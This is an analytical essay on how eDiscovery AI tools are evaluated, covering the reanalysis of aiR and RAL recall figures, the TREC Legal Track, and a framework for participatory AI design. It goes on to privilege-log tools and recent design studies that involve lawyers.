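In 2026, lawyers at the firm Redgrave compared two products from the software company Relativity. They reported 87.7% recall and 28.6% precision for Relativity's generative AI tool, aiR, and 64.4% recall and 39.2% precision for a process using its older machine-learning tool, RAL. Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalysed the firm's data in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* and concluded that the two recall figures measured different things.

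Redgrave tested both tools on 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. A senior expert judged a random sample of 1,000 and found 73 responsive, and Redgrave scored the tools against those judgments. Every document aiR selected counted, but a document RAL selected counted only if a team of junior contract lawyers also marked it responsive. Those lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered responsive, so RAL's recall could hardly have gone much above 64%, however well the software worked.

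Cormack and Grossman applied the same rule to both tools. Recall was 59.5% for aiR and 64% for RAL when the junior lawyers made the final decisions, and 88% for aiR and 97.2% for RAL when every document the software selected counted. RAL had selected 34,409 documents for review, about three-quarters of the collection, and handing all of them over would have meant very low precision, so its higher recall doesn't make it the better product. When Cormack and Grossman allowed for the number of documents each tool selected, the remaining differences were within the margin of error, which is wide because the sample contained only 73 responsive documents.

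The result also depended heavily on the expert's judgment. The expert rejected 61% of the documents that the junior lawyers had marked responsive, and accepted others that they had not. The two sides agreed on 32% of the documents that either had marked responsive. A tool could score well simply because whoever wrote its instructions thought more like the expert than the junior lawyers did.

The study covers one case, one review team and one set of aiR instructions, which Redgrave has kept confidential. Cormack and Grossman also have a stake in the outcome. They report that their own machine-learning method, trained on 2,000 of the junior lawyers' decisions, matched aiR using much less computing power.

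In 2011, Cormack and Grossman attributed most of the documents that reviewers had missed to error. They now interpret disagreement more cautiously, writing in the 2026 paper that it does not make either side's review unreasonable and that an expert's judgments are not infallible. The two positions are partly compatible, since the 2009 reviewers had the Topic Authority's written guidelines and overlooked messages that plainly fitted them. But the 2011 recall and precision figures count every departure from the Topic Authority's ruling as a mistake, including the debatable ones. The same expert can also judge a document differently on a second reading. In earlier work that Cormack and Grossman cite, a state archivist judged the same records twice, and the two sets of judgments overlapped by between 60% and 81%, depending on the category.

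## Who took part, who did not, and what they could decide

Each score in the Legal Track depended on one lawyer's view of relevance, so it matters who those lawyers were and whose side they took. Delgado and colleagues acknowledge that the circumstances were unusual and name several conditions that may be hard to reproduce in other fields.

Many organisations gave time and money for years, and the researchers had to keep adapting their methods to lawyers' problems, even when those problems did not match trends in their own discipline. The authors expect this kind of design to be out of reach for most communities without similar support.

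Litigators and computer scientists also had similar professional prestige, which probably made it easier for the 2009 Topic Authorities to tell technical teams that the teams had no systematic plan for defining relevance. A care assistant or benefits claimant with the same criticism of a developer's work might not voice it, or might be ignored.

The law also had rules about evidence, relevance and a lawyer's duty of care, so the computer scientists did not have to invent a standard for a proper document review. Lawyers could judge the results by rules they already followed. Delgado and colleagues doubt that a simulation would mean as much in a field without such rules, because people there might not agree on what counts as success.

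### The people who were missing

The organisers appealed to the legal profession, wrote open letters to judges, and offered discovery companies a chance to help create best-practice standards. Civil society groups and people who might one day sue or be sued took no part. Delgado and colleagues think a stronger focus on the public interest could have brought some of them in. These people had reason to care about the result. Legal commentators cited in the paper worry that running and auditing technology-assisted review (TAR) takes expensive expertise, which conflicts with the principle that parties should be able to take part in their own case.

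The Topic Authority acted for the side producing documents. Nobody in that role spoke for the side requesting them, which loses when a search misses a relevant document, and Delgado and colleagues do not discuss this further gap. The emphasis on recall gave the requesting side some protection, but recall counts only the documents that the Topic Authority considers relevant. If that lawyer reads a request too narrowly, the documents outside that reading are not counted, and a team can score 100% recall without finding any of them.

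Maura Grossman's guidelines for request 204 were broad, so the Topic Authorities did not necessarily read requests narrowly. But the design did not include a second lawyer to judge the same sample for the requesting side, so nobody knows how much that lawyer's judgments would have changed the scores.

The people whose work the software might replace had little say either. In the Legal Track, first-pass reviewers supplied thousands of judgments, but the paper describes no role for them in deciding what the software should do. Participatory design began with workers whose jobs were similarly at risk, and Delgado and colleagues recount an earlier project that applied it to discovery. In the 1990s, when firms were scanning and indexing paper documents, Jeanette Blomberg, Lucy Suchman and Randall Trigg built prototypes with litigation support staff. They looked for small ways to automate tedious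 work while leaving the staff in control.

### Four questions and four modes

In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado and colleagues built a framework to describe how much say a project gives the people it affects. They drew on nine traditions, including participatory design, social choice theory (which combines people's preferences mathematically) and deliberation theory (in which small groups argue over the options).

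The framework has four questions:

- **Why is participation needed?** Designers may expect a better product, or they may believe that people have a right to influence what affects them.
- **What is on the table?** Participants may comment on a screen layout, or they may help decide what the system is for.
- **Who is involved?** Designers may pick the participants themselves or let a community choose them.
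- **What form does participation take?** It may be a single survey or months of joint work.

For each question, a project can fall anywhere on a scale of four modes of participation: consult, include, collaborate and own. Suppose a hospital wants software to plan nurses' shifts. If the designers consult nurses, the nurses might rank three ready-made schedules. If the designers include them, the nurses discuss the merits of those schedules, and if they collaborate, the nurses help draw up new ones. Nurses who own the project also decide how to run it. The authors want designers to state how much power they are offering, so that nobody takes "participatory" to promise more. They don't claim that every project should aim for ownership.

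### What 80 projects offered

The authors then applied the framework to 80 research papers, mainly from computing and AI conferences, that described using participatory methods to design an AI system.

| Question | Findings from the 80 projects |
|---|---|
| Why? | All 80 aimed to improve the user experience; 52 aimed to match people's preferences and values; 8 involved people in shaping the system's scope and purpose |
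| What is on the table? | All 80 took input on the user interface; 8 took input on the model, such as its features or objective; none let participants rule out AI |
| Who? | Project leads chose the participants in 74; 6 relied on relationships with a community; 3 involved community members throughout |
| In what form? | 68 asked for preferences or values, through methods such as surveys, interviews and role-play; 57 of those did so only once |

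The finding that nobody could rule out AI is partly a result of how the authors chose the papers. They searched for descriptions of AI systems, and a project that dropped AI at its participants' request would probably not have produced one. Their interviews with 12 researchers and practitioners who had written papers in the sample are better evidence. The interviewees said that participants could often discuss how to deploy AI but not whether to deploy it.

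Most interviewees wanted to offer more participation than they did. Industry researchers had to fit participation to targets set by management, and academics needed quick publications and funding for students. One interviewee admitted, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but thought this better than nothing. The authors disagree that some participation is always better than none, because it can exploit people's labour or make a decision look shared when the designers have already made it.

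For the survey, the authors interviewed people who ran projects but not those who took part, a gap they acknowledge. They also relied on what researchers chose to write up and may have missed work published outside computing conferences.

The figures date from 2023, and later work doesn't update them directly. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogued 131 initiatives and found that people most often took part in defining the problem, evaluating the system and governing its use. In the earlier survey, 8 of 80 projects let people influence the purpose. The difference may not show progress, because Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, and many of the 80 might not have qualified. Both surveys found that participants seldom help develop the model.

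Critics still describe much the same pattern. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) draws on the 80-project review to argue that participation often takes AI for granted and leaves its claimed benefits unexamined. According to *The urban right to AI* (2026), many projects still consult people briefly after setting the objectives, and few give them rights, such as the right to contest the system's decisions, once it is in use. But the studies it cites for these claims are from 2020 to 2022, so it is weak evidence about practice in 2026.

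### Proxies

Delgado and colleagues also found that designers often use a proxy, a person or model that stands in for the stakeholders. They describe three kinds of proxy.

**Human stand-ins** speak for people they know or resemble. In one education project, teachers played children to help design a robot's behaviour. For a health-counselling chatbot, actors played patients. A stand-in may misrepresent the group, and members of a group disagree with one another. Designers also tend to pick people they can easily reach, which can leave out the most marginalised.

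**Mediators** are specialists in user research who pass information between stakeholders and engineers. They can explain technical choices in ordinary language and temper engineers' enthusiasm. They can also emphasize some stakeholders' views and omit others, and engineers may never hear from stakeholders directly. One interviewee on the technical side recalled hardly getting to talk to the participants.

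Algorithmic proxies are models trained on people's stated preferences and used to vote on their behalf. One project used them to allocate resources because volunteers had only about a minute for each decision. But participants' priorities shifted while they were still training the model. After making a series of comparisons, someone who first wanted resources nearby might come to give weight to poverty elsewhere, and a model trained on their earlier answers would no longer reflect their views.

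### The Legal Track in the framework

Delgado published the framework after the Legal Track study, so where the track fits in it is a matter of interpretation. On the framework's question of why people participate, lawyers came close to owning the project, because Jason Baron proposed it to solve a problem in litigation and lawyers wrote the mock lawsuits.

The lawyers had less power over the technology. The Topic Authority defined relevance, but the teams chose their own models. Still, the track was an evaluation, so poor results could have given lawyers grounds to reject the software in their own practice. None of the 80 projects offered participants a comparable choice.

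The Legal Track was least impressive in who took part. Lawyers recruited other lawyers, largely through the Sedona Conference, so the profession helped choose its own representatives. This was unusual. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, examined 37 projects, including the Legal Track, and found that AI researchers or practitioners usually started the recruitment. They praise the Legal Track paper as one of a few rich accounts of how researchers and their partners built a collaboration. But they found that projects mostly recruit a system's users or the people who label its data, and the Legal Track did the same, with litigators as users and first-pass reviewers as labellers. Litigants were in a similar position to patients in another project in the sample, a tool for healthcare workers, which left patients out partly because their connection to it was less direct.

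Participation was closest to collaboration, since Topic Authorities worked with teams throughout a round and the organisers revised later rounds in response to their criticism. Most of the 80 projects involved their participants only once.

The track also relied on proxies, with each Topic Authority standing in for a fictional client. TAR resembles an algorithmic proxy, since it extends a lawyer's judgments to documents the lawyer has not read. It can also become outdated because, as Delgado and colleagues point out in the Legal Track paper, a lawyer's idea of relevance can change during a review as new facts emerge and strategy shifts. The version of TAR that keeps learning from reviewers' decisions is more likely to reflect those changes.

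### The privilege-log tool

Delgado now applies participatory design at the company Lighthouse. In its 2024 announcement of his promotion, he said that designers achieve alignment (making AI act in line with human values) "by including the relevant humans in key moments of the design ...". He rejected the idea that alignment is an abstract computational process. Lighthouse (2025) says his approach involves stakeholders from the moment the problem is defined. Neither statement specifies who the relevant people are, which is contentious in a lawsuit.

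The company's main example is a tool for privilege logs that it built with the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Cleary and Lighthouse Win “Best Provider Collaboration” at American Lawyer Industry Awards* (2024), a predictive language model helps identify privileged documents, and a generative model drafts the log entries. In the first major test, the tool produced an 80,000-line log that the opposing party accepted without challenge.

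The firm's head of e-discovery, CJ Mahoney, seems to have had real influence on Lighthouse's products. Moran, in *Partners in Innovating with AI*, reports that Mahoney helped develop the algorithms for identifying privilege, then proposed adapting them to find responsive documents in a merger investigation. An older TAR process had achieved only single-digit precision there, and Mahoney says precision improved tenfold. By that account, a lawyer changed the software's purpose, which participants could do in few of the 80 research projects.

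Other lawyers have had a smaller role. Boone (2025), in *What Working on a 200,000-Line Privilege Log Taught Me About Generative AI*, describes a privilege log for regulators who had warned they would not accept generic descriptions. Lighthouse staff wrote a prompt, ran it on a sample of privileged documents and sent the results to the client's outside lawyers. The staff revised the prompt in response to the lawyers' comments until the lawyers were satisfied, then ran it on the full set. These lawyers could change how the tool described documents and could judge the samples in detail because they knew the case. Boone doesn't describe them choosing the model or deciding whether to use one.

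The log's acceptance is weak evidence that it was accurate. An opponent sees descriptions of the withheld documents but not the documents, and may not think a challenge worth the cost. If the company had wrongly claimed privilege in 5% of the 80,000 entries, it would have withheld 4,000 documents that the other side should have received, and the log might have looked just as convincing. The opposite mistake, handing over a privileged document, doesn't appear in the log. To measure both errors, independent lawyers would have to check random samples of the withheld documents and of the produced ones.

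The same objection applies to a 200,000-entry log that the Federal Trade Commission accepted without challenge, according to CCBJ's *Lighthouse Launches Industry's First AI-Powered Privilege Review*. A regulator also has to work from the descriptions, though it may read them more critically than a private opponent would.

The two parts of the tool also carry different risks. EDRM's *Defensible by Design* reports that a panel of practitioners considered AI low-risk for drafting log entries but high-risk for deciding which documents are privileged. The panel thought the second use needs sampling, validation and human oversight. A log entry can be well written even if the document it describes was never privileged.

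Moran gives some figures for sorting documents, including 75% recall in one review and later precision and recall "well above 80 percent" for privilege and responsiveness. The article gives no sample sizes or error margins, and the figures do not come from the 80,000-line log. All the accounts of the collaboration come from the two companies or their staff, and both companies have products and services to sell. The accounts are good evidence that lawyers helped shape the tool, which both partners describe in some detail, but not that it works as well as the partners suggest. They also describe no role for opposing parties, who depend on an honest log as much as the client does.

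### Other recent work with lawyers

Academic researchers have also tried to bring lawyers into design, usually for much less time than the Legal Track did. In *Designing Human-AI System for Legal Research* (April 2025), Guan, Zou and colleagues studied how practitioners in China look for earlier court decisions that might guide a case. They recruited five people, most of them junior lawyers, through a co-author who was also a junior lawyer. The researchers watched the participants search and think aloud, then interviewed them.

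The participants revealed problems that an outsider could easily miss. One explained that courts use different terms for a year-end bonus, so a lawyer has to run separate searches and sort through the overlapping results. Another switched between browser and text editor seven times to refine a single note. The participants wanted AI to suggest search terms and summarise documents but preferred to do the searching and legal reasoning themselves.

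Guan and colleagues then designed a prototype based on what participants said and did, with suggested search terms and adjustable levels of detail. The paper doesn't report that participants helped design it or tried it. In Delgado's terms, this is consultation. The study also found that senior lawyers, clients and judges use the results of these searches, but the researchers did not interview them as separate groups.

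In *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (September 2025), Swoopes, Gu and Glassman cited the Legal Track as evidence that designing with legal experts can help bridge the gap between law and computer science, but needs sustained structures. In their own, much shorter study, they showed 22 legal professionals three existing prototypes in sessions of 60 to 75 minutes and asked whether and how they would use them. One prototype had started out as a tool for comparing scientific abstracts. The participants could explain what would suit legal work, but they had no continuing role in building the tools. The study did not test the lesson about long-term collaboration that it drew from Delgado's case.

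In *Drawing Out Legal Risks* (June 2026), Mansi, Kim and colleagues gave two lawyers a much larger part, working with them for two years on the legal risks of medical AI in the United States. The two lawyers helped write interview questions and fictional cases, including one in which a hospital's translation tool accidentally sent patients' private information to an outside language model. Eight other lawyers then wrote legal memos on the cases and gave 15-minute follow-up interviews.

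The two partners helped analyse the memos and turn them into flowcharts and a timeline of precautions for hospitals. They influenced advice about buying and using a medical AI tool, but did not design one. The advice did address whether a human translator would be better, which participants in AI projects rarely get to decide. The lawyers mainly recommended that patients refuse the tool.

The written cases also addressed a problem with the Legal Track, where a Topic Authority never had to argue for the party requesting the documents. In the translation case, Mansi and colleagues asked each lawyer to advise the patient first and then defend the doctor. The lawyers had to consider what each side would need to prove, and they concluded that patients would probably sue but would struggle to win. But the study still relied on lawyers to speak for patients and doctors, and its strategies mainly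 address the interests of hospitals, which the lawyers thought had the most power to reduce the risks.
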